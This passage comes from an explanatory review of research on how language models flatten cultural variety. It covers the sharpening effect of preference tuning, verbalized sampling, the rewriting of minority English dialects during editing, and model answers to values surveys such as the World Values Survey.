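−β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is largest when *q(y)* is proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward turns exp(α log p(y)/β) into p(y) raised to the power α/β, so

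q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the factor exp(u(y)/β) is the same for all of them, so tuning raises their original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. This is the conformist rule with 1 + α/β as the sharpening exponent. If α is half of β, the exponent is 1.5. The factor exp(u(y)/β) corresponds to content bias. If raters consider a dialect less suitable for a business letter, tuning reduces its share even without typicality bias.

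To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both ±0.07. Some of this preference may be for clearer writing, since answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in quality.

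These estimates don't give the exponent directly, because it also depends on β. The study measured probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The formula also sharpens the distribution over answers rather than over cultural forms, so a minority tradition with one standard wording could gain share relative to a majority tradition whose wording varies, as Diwali does in the table when the power applies to whole answers.

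Preference tuning cannot account for all the lost variety either. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter model's poems at each stage of training, scoring it as 1 minus the poems' average cosine similarity. The score was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and 10.8% after preference tuning. More than two thirds of the drop came before preference tuning. Part of that early drop may be harmless, since pretrained models often wander off the subject, which also raises the score.

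### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues test a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no retraining. The user asks for several answers, say five, with a probability for each. The researchers reason that a tuned model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but when asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it gives a typical spread of jokes, which should be closer to what it learned in pretraining.

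In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it kept the diversity score for poems at around 30% after preference tuning. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also found the method's outputs more diverse.

| | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
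|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for an ordinary list achieves nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities helped little on simple questions with many valid answers. When asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with a plain request for all of them and 87.2% with a verbalized prompt, which asks for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with the verbalized prompt.

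More varied output does not necessarily contain more real minority forms. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde studied character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models (*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, 2026). Banning the most overused names made the models repeat other names instead, and more than halved the share of names found in civil registries. Combining verbalized sampling with a running count of names cut the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4% and kept the share of registry names close to its original level.

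### Output compared with training data

Most companies keep their training data private, so Zhang and colleagues used RedPajama, an open collection of web text, as a stand-in. They counted how often each US state appears in it and asked models to name a state. When asked directly, the models kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas, much as we would expect under a conformist rule. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave in verbalized sampling, averaged over ten trials, were close to the proportions in RedPajama.

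Other comparisons find a concentration that majority copying cannot explain. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or vegetables, and also to pick a word. The requested temperature was 1, which does not sharpen the output distribution. On average, the most common answer made up 63% of responses, compared with the 12% expected if models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to how often the words occur in ordinary text. But the most common answer was the most frequent of those words in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 cases. Models said "carrot" far more often than "potato", although "potato" is the more common word, and 46% of the answers to "pick a word" were "serendipity".

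A word's overall frequency is an imperfect baseline, because "potato" may be common in recipes without being a common answer to a request for a vegetable. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, calls this problem context shift. Models mostly write explanations, while their training data also contain novels, forum posts and much else. Headings were on average about 170 times as common in the output of 13 models as in samples of training text, but a fair comparison would use only explanatory documents. Parikh's comparison with people avoids some of this difficulty. In 18 of 20 categories, models' answers were more concentrated than those of people asked to list members of the category.

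In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) could examine the training data of one model, OLMo 3, because its developers publish it. They asked OLMo 3 and three commercial models for 20,000 stories without specifying a subject. More than half contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 recurring words. The table shows how often two of these words appear per million words.

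| | "Elias" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in its later training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |
| Published novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |

Only about 4% of the stories in the later training data contained any of the 11 words, so the models had turned a rare pattern into a dominant one, which content bias can do but sharpening cannot. The words were more common in the preference data (8.0% of stories) than in the example answers (3.0%). Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving harmless stories such as those about lighthouse keepers, but they have not tested this explanation.

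### Which topics gain and lose in post-training

When a model's training data are unavailable, its pretrained version can serve as the baseline. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared the solutions to climate change mentioned by pretrained and tuned versions of eight model families. It used 64 wordings of the question, with 50 answers to each, and sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics. The comparison isolates changes made after pretraining, but it cannot detect whether the pretrained model already favoured common solutions beyond their share of the training data.

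Tuning made renewable energy much more prominent. The odds of a mention were about 45 times as high in large tuned models as in the smaller pretrained models. At that ratio, a topic that appeared in 20% of answers would rise to about 92%. Alternative economic systems, social or political approaches, and nuclear energy became less common, although recent commercial models mention nuclear energy much more often. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common and reform of landlordship became less common.

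Some of the losses may come from brevity, since the tuned models gave shorter answers with less room for secondary ideas. The gains also don't all go to mainstream positions. Universal basic income, for example, isn't the dominant policy on poverty in most countries, so its rise looks more like a preference for particular content than conformity.

### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models produced the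 same one word for word.

These results show that model outputs are similar, but they include no matched baseline from training data or from people. Different models learn from much the same web pages, so they would often give the same answers even if each accurately reproduced the proportions in its training data. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* reports the researchers' fear that Western metaphors such as "time is a river" could crowd out other traditions, but the similarity scores cannot show whether that is happening.

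Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the answers of 43 of the models. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers have a typical cosine of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a typical cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore do converge, but less than it first appeared.

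The re-examination also found that 90% of the answers to the request for a metaphor about time mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models may be making the comparison only as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to check against but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

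### Models that are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues also compared four small instruction-tuned models' answers to three large opinion surveys with people's answers. For each model, they divided the probability that two randomly drawn answers match by the same probability for people, and called the result the collision ratio. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were more uniform than people's, while the fourth had a ratio close to 1. In a programming task, two of the four models produced more varied solutions than human programmers did, and the other two produced less varied ones.

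Fine-tuning on human examples moved the ratios toward 1, whether they had started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. With fewer answers, fine-tuning could move a ratio away from 1. The ratio that had started near 1 rose to 2.2 on one American survey before falling back. In theory, fine-tuning on limited data can make a model either too varied or too uniform, but the clearest cases of excess variety came from small models trained from scratch and from programs written before fine-tuning.

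Language models therefore do not have to produce uniform output. More examples reduce the errors caused by limited data, but more preference data would not remove typicality bias, because raters are partly rewarding typicality itself.

A model can have a collision ratio of 1 and still give minority forms the wrong share. If 80% of a community uses one greeting and 20% uses another, a model that reverses the proportions has the same collision probability as the community, 0.68.

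## Do language models rewrite minority dialects into standard English?

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or social group. The standard variety is also a dialect, and differs from the others mainly in that schools, courts and publishers enforce it. Other dialects have rules too, so a sentence that looks like a mistake to an outsider may follow those rules.

African American English has more than 30 million speakers. "He be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school, not that he is walking there now (habitual "be"). Speakers can also drop a form of "to be", as in "she fun" (copula deletion), and use several negative words for a single negation, as in "I ain't doing nothing wrong" (negative concord). Linguists have regarded the dialect as a rule-governed system since William Labov's work of 1972, as De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) note in *Evaluating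 Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. Usage varies by region and generation.

Linguists use the term "World Englishes" for the varieties of English that have developed around the world, many of them in former British colonies. Indian English has "prepone" (to move something to an earlier time) and "do the needful" (to do what is necessary). In Singaporean English, to "chope" a seat is to reserve it, and particles such as "lah" adjust how assertive a remark sounds. In Nigerian English, "my dear" can express solidarity rather than affection. Singaporean English differs especially sharply from the American standard because it grew out of contact between several languages. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), models lost more accuracy on questions in Singaporean English than in any other dialect tested.

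### How models continue African American English

Someone who begins a tweet in African American English will usually finish it that way, so a model that matched its training data should do the same, however rare the dialect is overall. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested this on 17,479 tweets from accounts that earlier research had linked to African American users by location and social network. A Gemini model translated each tweet into Standard American English. The researchers then split both versions into a beginning and a continuation, and measured how probable each continuation was under six open-weight models (which anyone can download and inspect) with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

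After a standard beginning, all six models gave the standard continuation the higher probability. They also did so after a beginning in African American English. The researchers combined the two results into one score:

log P(standard | standard) − log P(dialect | standard) + log P(standard | dialect) − log P(dialect | dialect)

The word after each bar names the variety in which the beginning is written. A model that favours the matching continuation by the same margin in both cases scores 0, and a positive score means an overall preference for standard English. The six models scored between 35 and 89. In every model, the preference was strongest in response to clause-level grammar, especially negative concord. Words placed before the verb, such as "done" in "she done finished", had a fairly strong effect, while habitual "be" and auxiliaries such as "finna" had a weaker one.

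The score probably overstates the bias against the dialect itself. Some tweets contain spellings such as "Fone" and "Upp", and any one unusual spelling is improbable. A language model wrote the standard continuations in tidy prose, which tends to be predictable to other language models. The differences between features are better evidence that grammar matters, since tweets of every kind presumably have untidy spelling.

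The researchers also had the models choose between the two continuations. After a beginning in the dialect, four of the six models chose the standard continuation 55% to 70% of the time. A DeepSeek model was evenly split, and Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63% of the time. But these percentages depend heavily on where the sentence is cut. When the researchers cut each sentence at the midpoint, the share of cases in which Phi-4 chose the dialect rose from 40% to 60%. They attribute this to missing or repeated words where halves of different versions meet. The preference for the standard is therefore clearer in the probabilities than in the models' explicit choices.

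### Steering a model toward the dialect

The same researchers tried to reduce the preference by activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs, without retraining. Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for 7,000 pairs of texts, subtracted the standard version's activations from the dialect version's, and averaged the differences. The result for each layer was a direction *v* that points from standard English toward African American English.

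To find the layers that matter most, they added random noise to the model's representation of dialect words, then restored one layer at a time and checked how far the preference for the dialect continuation came back. In the four most influential layers they changed the activations *h* at every token to

h′ = h + βwv

where *w* is larger for more influential layers and β sets the overall strength. The table shows how much each remedy increased the share of dialect beginnings for which a model chose the dialect continuation.

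| Remedy | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An instruction to treat the two dialects as equivalent | 2 to 6 |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 5 to 10 |
| Fine-tuning on matching continuations | 6 to 12 |
| Activation steering | 18 to 24 |

Steered models chose the dialect 50% to 66% of the time, and their choices after beginnings in standard English changed by less than 3 points. But the probability score fell by only 7% to 21%, so most of the gap it measures remained.

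The first row is a weak test of prompting because the instruction was to judge by meaning and disregard dialect wording, not to match the writer. Elsewhere in the study, when asked for the most stylistically consistent continuation, the four models that had favoured the standard still chose it 51% to 63% of the time.

Three native speakers on the research team then compared the models' continuations with and without steering, not knowing which was which. They judged the steered text the better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of comparisons and the unsteered text in 10%. They also found exaggerated dialect in 35% of the unsteered continuations but only 5% of the steered ones. Without steering, the models tended both to replace the writer's dialect and to caricature it, and steering reduced both problems. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so a developer could build it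 into a service, but users of a commercial chatbot cannot apply it themselves.

### Edited emails in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

Many people encounter this problem when they ask a model to tidy up their writing. For *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, of which 601 were in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and, for comparison, 539 in American English. They listed 108 markers of the three non-American varieties and had five small open models (7 or 8 billion parameters each) edit every text. One prompt was "Make this text more professional & grammatically correct".

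The texts contained 624 markers, which gave the five models 3,120 chances to remove one.

| Type of marker | Example of a change | Chances | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Respected sir" to "Hello" | 990 | 708 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" to "discuss" | 830 | 467 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "revert back" to "respond" | 1,300 | 482 | 37.1% |
| All | | 3,120 | 1,657 | 53.1% |

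The paper's headline figure, an average erasure rate of about 10%, is much lower and doesn't fit these counts. It covers all three prompts, but the rate for the "professional" prompt alone is still only 11.6%. The average appears to count texts with no markers as zeros, although according to the paper it leaves them out. The reported statistics cover 7,450 outputs per prompt, which is all 1,490 texts times five models. There are only 624 markers, so most of the texts can't contain any. If 22% of the texts held all the markers and lost 53% of them, the average over all texts would be about 11.6%. For someone who writes in one of these varieties, the 53% is more relevant.

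Another prompt, which asked the models to improve clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions", cut the average erasure rate by 29% compared with the "professional" prompt. The zeros lower both averages by the same proportion, so this relative reduction should hold without them, which would bring the 53% loss down to about 38%. Some markers that remained also lost their social meaning, and such cases rose from 8% to 23% in Mistral-7B's edits. For example, "kindly" can show respect to a superior in Indian English, but in the edited text it was merely polite.

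Forcing models to copy the marked phrases worked better, with a 47% reduction on a sample of 200 texts. But this requires a list of phrases to protect and leaves other expressions unprotected.

The models differed widely. Under the "professional" prompt, the average erasure rate was 20.5% for Mistral-7B and 3.5% for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen's edits were the least similar in meaning to the originals, so its low rate may not reflect careful editing. The study did not include judgments of the results from speakers of the three varieties.

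### British abstracts that look American

A trained classifier can detect subtler habits of style that lists of markers miss. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), Utami and Sasano trained classifiers to guess an author's native language from the abstract of a scientific paper, with American and British English as separate categories. They then had language models rewrite the abstracts using three prompts, which ranged from light proofreading to fully improving the fluency.

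One test used 400 abstracts from 2015 or earlier, 50 from each of eight groups of authors. A classifier correctly identified 28 of the 50 British abstracts before GPT-4o rewrote them and about six on average afterwards. The reported error rates imply that the number of abstracts the classifier wrongly labelled American rose from about 23 to 76.

The number of abstracts wrongly labelled Korean also rose, from about 9 to 47, but GPT-4o is unlikely to have given them a Korean style. More likely, rewriting removed the features that the classifier relied on, and the classifier then defaulted to a few labels. The move from British to American English is easier to interpret, since the two differ in known ways, such as spelling. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, reports that the linguist Christian Mair similarly found that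 ChatGPT often slips into American English after being asked to keep to British English.

Utami and Sasano inferred native language from names and affiliations, so some labels are probably wrong. They also consider the experiment an upper limit on what happens in practice, because few researchers run a whole abstract through one model. Published abstracts had already become harder to tell apart before ChatGPT appeared.

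### Do people who ask for "professional" text want the standard form?

For many of the grammar markers, one can reasonably argue that the models are only doing what users ask. Someone who requests professional, grammatical prose may well want "discuss about" changed to "discuss", particularly in a letter to an employer in London or New York.

This explanation works less well for politeness. The models removed politeness markers more often than any other kind of marker, even though "Respected sir" is already more formal than "Hello." A businesswoman in Mumbai who writes to a client in Delhi may want to sound professional by Indian standards, and the prompt did not say whose standards to apply. A preference for standard English also can't explain why a rewritten British abstract would look American, since British scientific prose is already a standard form.

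The loss also doesn't depend on the word "professional". When Navneet and colleagues asked only for better clarity and grammar, the average erasure rate fell by just 19%. That prompt still asked for corrections, but van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested one that did not. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised 300 personal stories, some of them transcripts of speech. All three models shifted 13 measures of style in the same directions, whether the prompt said "improve" or only "rewrite". They used fewer contractions, fewer words such as "I" and "my", and a more varied vocabulary with longer words.

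Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced these changes by 32%, close to the 29% reduction for regional markers. The instruction did more to stop models from adding flourishes than from removing contractions and other informal features. The stories were not chosen for their dialect, so the experiment shows a general tendency toward polished prose, which would affect dialect writers along with everyone else. It also suggests that larger commercial models behave like the small ones Navneet and colleagues tested.

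In the study of tweets, nobody asked for an edit, so users' wishes can explain some of the corrections but not the whole pattern. Comparing models with human editors would help separate the corrections users want from those a model makes regardless. An Indian editor asked to make an email more professional might also cut "do the needful", but would probably keep "Respected sir" in a letter to a headmaster.

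### Exaggerated and invented features

Asking for a dialect can produce the opposite failure. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models for tweets in the dialect and compared them with about 110,000 real tweets that showed signs of it. The table shows how many sentences per 10,000 contain each feature.

| | Human tweets | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
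|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| "Done", as in "I done lost my wallet" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, but used habitual "be" only a tenth as often. GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people and "ain't" half as often. Each model distorts the dialect in its own way, rather than simply standardizing it or exaggerating every feature. A count of all dialect features together could be close to the human total and hide this distortion.

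Dunlap and McCoy also had the models speak as African Americans telling their life stories, and compared them with 272 real interviews. All three models used habitual "be" and negative concord less than the interviewees did. However, the models' prompt asked only for natural conversation from an African American man or woman from a particular city, without mentioning the dialect, so the prompt may explain some of the shortfall.

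The content of the generated interviews was also a caricature. In a sample of them, speakers often described absent fathers, gangs and poverty, with basketball or the army as the way out. Many of the stories were similar, and some also expressed pride in Black history and in the dialect. The three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

A model can also mix a dialect with a different language. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result exaggerated Nigerian features and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which is a separate language. Nigerian academics write their abstracts in a formal English close to the British standard, so a faithful version might have differed from the original in only a few words.

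*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026) reports problems when a language model applies rules from a reference atlas of English grammar. An earlier system of this kind began a question meant to be in Irish English with "Thou have any tips", which Irish readers found archaic. The atlas records what linguists have observed somewhere in a country, whether or not people there commonly write that way today. *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language* (Foo and Li, 2026) reports that models that write Singaporean English realistically tend to reproduce the habits of a particular period, while those that avoid this tend to sound inauthentic.

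### Recognizing a dialect without using it

A model might avoid a dialect because it doesn't recognise it. De Timmerman and colleagues tested this with 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between African American speakers. In the first task, models had to detect five grammatical features. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it reasoned before answering, scoring up to 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed features and false alarms. Without reasoning, it scored no higher than 0.69.

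In the second task, the models wrote the next turn of each conversation from a prompt that did not mention dialect. At least one of the five features appeared in 14% of the turns that people had spoken, but in only 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns. The reasoning version of Gemini was the best at detecting the features but used them least, so a failure to recognise the dialect can't explain its low rate. Each model also received a one-line summary of what to say, in standard English, which may have encouraged it to write in standard English. The human sample had only 100 turns, so the true human rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%.

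*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives further evidence that models distinguish African American English from standard English. A simple classifier could identify the dialect of a question from the activations of nine models at least 99% of the time. Yet models, even GPT-5.5, solved reasoning problems less well when the question was in African American English. Yang examined several stages of development and found no single cause. Models that score answers during preference tuning gave higher scores to isolated words from the dialect than to standard ones, but often gave lower scores to full passages in the dialect, depending on the model and the task. In terms of cultural evolution, this is an inconsistent content bias.

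Recognition is harder when a model must choose among many national varieties. Oh and colleagues gave 17 models synthetic conversations in nine national Englishes, and the best model identified about 70% correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in 33% of cases and mistook it for American English in 31%. This mistake could lead a model to answer a Canadian in American spelling even if it has no bias toward American spelling.

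A low rate of dialect features is not always a loss. Oh and colleagues asked linguists who were native speakers which features a chatbot should use in its own replies. For some dialects, the linguists rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in the atlas. When other native speakers compared two versions of a chatbot's replies, they preferred the one with less dialect grammar in 81% of cases and the one with more in 4%. The rate at which people use these features is a fair baseline when a model continues someone's tweet or speaks in a person's place, but not when a chatbot answers in its own voice. Whether speakers want a chatbot to use their dialect at all is a separate question.

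Earlier research was mostly about prejudice. Ugwuanyi cites two studies from 2024. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave more stereotyped and demeaning replies to non-standard varieties. In the other, models tended to assign speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, and neither study measured how often a model rewrites a dialect.

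### Dialects of other languages

Evidence about languages other than English is scarcer, and much of it concerns how well models process dialects rather than how often they replace them. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) contrasts the German dialects of South Tyrol, an Italian province, with Kurdish. About 300,000 people use the South Tyrolean dialects in everyday life, including in informal writing. These dialects are largely absent from training data, and developers rarely test models on them separately from German as a whole. Kurdish has more than 40 million speakers across several countries, some of which have suppressed it, and its varieties differ in spelling. Sorani and Kurmanji have modest digital resources, but Southern Kurdish, Hawrami and Zazaki have almost none.

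Tokenization adds to the difficulty. The software that divides text into tokens keeps common strings of letters whole, so it may split a dialect word into five or six tokens but leave a common English word as one. When this happens, dialect writers pay more for services that charge by the token, and their conversations reach a model's length limit sooner. The effect varies by dialect. Yang found that African American English needed slightly more tokens per word than standard English, while texts in Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than their American counterparts. Splitting all text into single characters, so that every word is divided the same way, did not close the accuracy gap for African American English.

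Steering may work beyond English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a 2026 study in which Elozeiri and colleagues steered models toward particular Arabic dialects but did not measure bias against those dialects.

In many of these places, counting replacements will also require comparing a model's output with what people there normally write in the same situation. South Tyroleans text their friends in dialect but write to the tax office in standard German, so a model replaces dialect when it puts a text to a friend into standard German, but not when it drafts a letter to the tax office that way.

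## Whose values and literary forms do language models produce by default?

A text can keep its dialect and still lose the values or kind of plot its readers expect. Values are harder to spot than dialect words, so most researchers ask models about them directly, using questions written for people.

### Putting a values survey to a model

The World Values Survey polls representative samples in 120 countries and territories about topics such as religion, family and trust. Researchers ask a language model the same questions, tell it to reply with only a number or an option, and measure how far its answers are from each country's average.

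*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, used the ten questions that underlie the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn. The map places countries on two scales. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

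Researchers draw the map using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that vary most between countries. They place a model on the map by applying the same weights to its answers. The straight-line distance between the model and a country then measures how different their answers are.

The final version of the study covers five OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o from May 2024. When asked to answer as "an average human being", GPT-4o gave answers 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's, and all five models leaned toward self-expression values. Naming a country in the prompt usually brought the answers closer to that country's. When GPT-4o was asked to answer as someone born and living in a given country, its average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20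 to 2.43.

### Newer models and Chinese models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell on the self-expression side, averaging 2.97, compared with 0.38 for the average country. Most of the prompts asked for an average or typical person, so the average country is a reasonable target, although it gives small countries as much weight as large ones. On the other scale, the models ranged from −1.72 (GPT-4o mini, the most traditional) to 3.96 (a small Qwen model, the most secular), so "Western" describes them only loosely.

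In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American language models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4. Every model they could score gave answers closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents, even though the Chinese government requires Chinese companies to embed socialist values in their models. The tests were a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. On the World Values Survey questions, the cosine similarity was 0.30 lower for Chinese respondents than for American respondents, and having a Chinese developer narrowed that difference by only 0.03.

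Some of the difference comes from a few questions. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence, because even the average Chinese answers on it were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

Other studies differ on how closely Chinese models match Chinese values. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures on dimensions such as individualism. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 stayed close to American answers even when the questions were in Chinese, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could come acceptably close to Chinese ones. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that none of eight flagship models, two of them Chinese, strongly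 matched China. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen closely matched Chinese values on all of Hofstede's dimensions, while DeepSeek differed on several.

Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes for the American lean. About half of all web text is in English, Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones, and tuning for harmlessness may favour the values of people who rank care above loyalty. Nobody has tested these explanations, because companies keep their training data private. Without that data, the surveys also cannot show whether models copy an American majority in it or exaggerate one. The surveys compare models' answers with people's, and the people who answer a survey in Jordan, for example, may have written very little of the web.

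### Does asking in another language help?

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions, asked in seven languages, with the answers of people in 13 countries. It scores the gap between model and human answers from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. When the questions were in English and named no country, the gaps averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much the gap shrank when the questions were in the local language, with or without naming the country. A negative number means the gap grew.

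| | Local language only | "I am from Jordan" | "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | "How would someone from Jordan answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, which suggests that the models know more about local values than they express by default. (Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions.)

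The gaps can't shrink to zero, because each model gave a single answer and people within a population disagree. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, the best possible answer still leaves a gap of 0.38. The changes in the table are therefore easier to interpret than the gaps.

Forecasts improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and on questions about religion. They barely improved for Britain, Canada and the United States, where there was less to correct. GPT-5.4 also failed to predict the unusually high trust that people in China report in their institutions. Models built for a particular language did no better overall. Jais, which specializes in Arabic, moved slightly away from local opinion when asked to forecast it, while all four general models moved closer.

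### Do survey answers predict what a model does?

A model's position on a cultural map means little if it changes with the wording of the prompt. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind these surveys: that a model's answers are stable, that agreement with a culture on a few issues extends to others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. It finds significant problems with the approach.

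Nguyen and Ahmad give an idea of the size of the instability. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

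The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of a model's answers over repeated runs plus their standard deviation over different wordings. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), so in those cases the noise was larger than the typical difference between models.

However, the denominator compares models only with one another, not with countries. If all the models gave nearly the same liberal answer, the ratio could be high even though they were all far from Jordan. The finding is a good reason to distrust rankings of individual models, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that they share a lean.

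Whether the lean affects ordinary answers is a separate question. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked ten basic values, such as power and hedonism, for eight open models, using both questionnaires and the probabilities that the models gave to prewritten replies to real users' requests. The rankings from two questionnaires agreed fairly well with each other (average rank correlation 0.74) but much less with the ranking from the replies (about 0.3). People's questionnaire answers, by contrast, did help predict which replies they identified with.

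Song and colleagues also told the models to adopt demographic identities. This shifted the questionnaire answers as human data would suggest but had no such effect on the replies. A prompt that makes a model answer a survey like a Jordanian may therefore have little effect on the advice it gives Jordanians. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found an even weaker link, a correlation of 0.09 between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their behaviour. But that test covered traits such as verbosity, which have little to do with culture.

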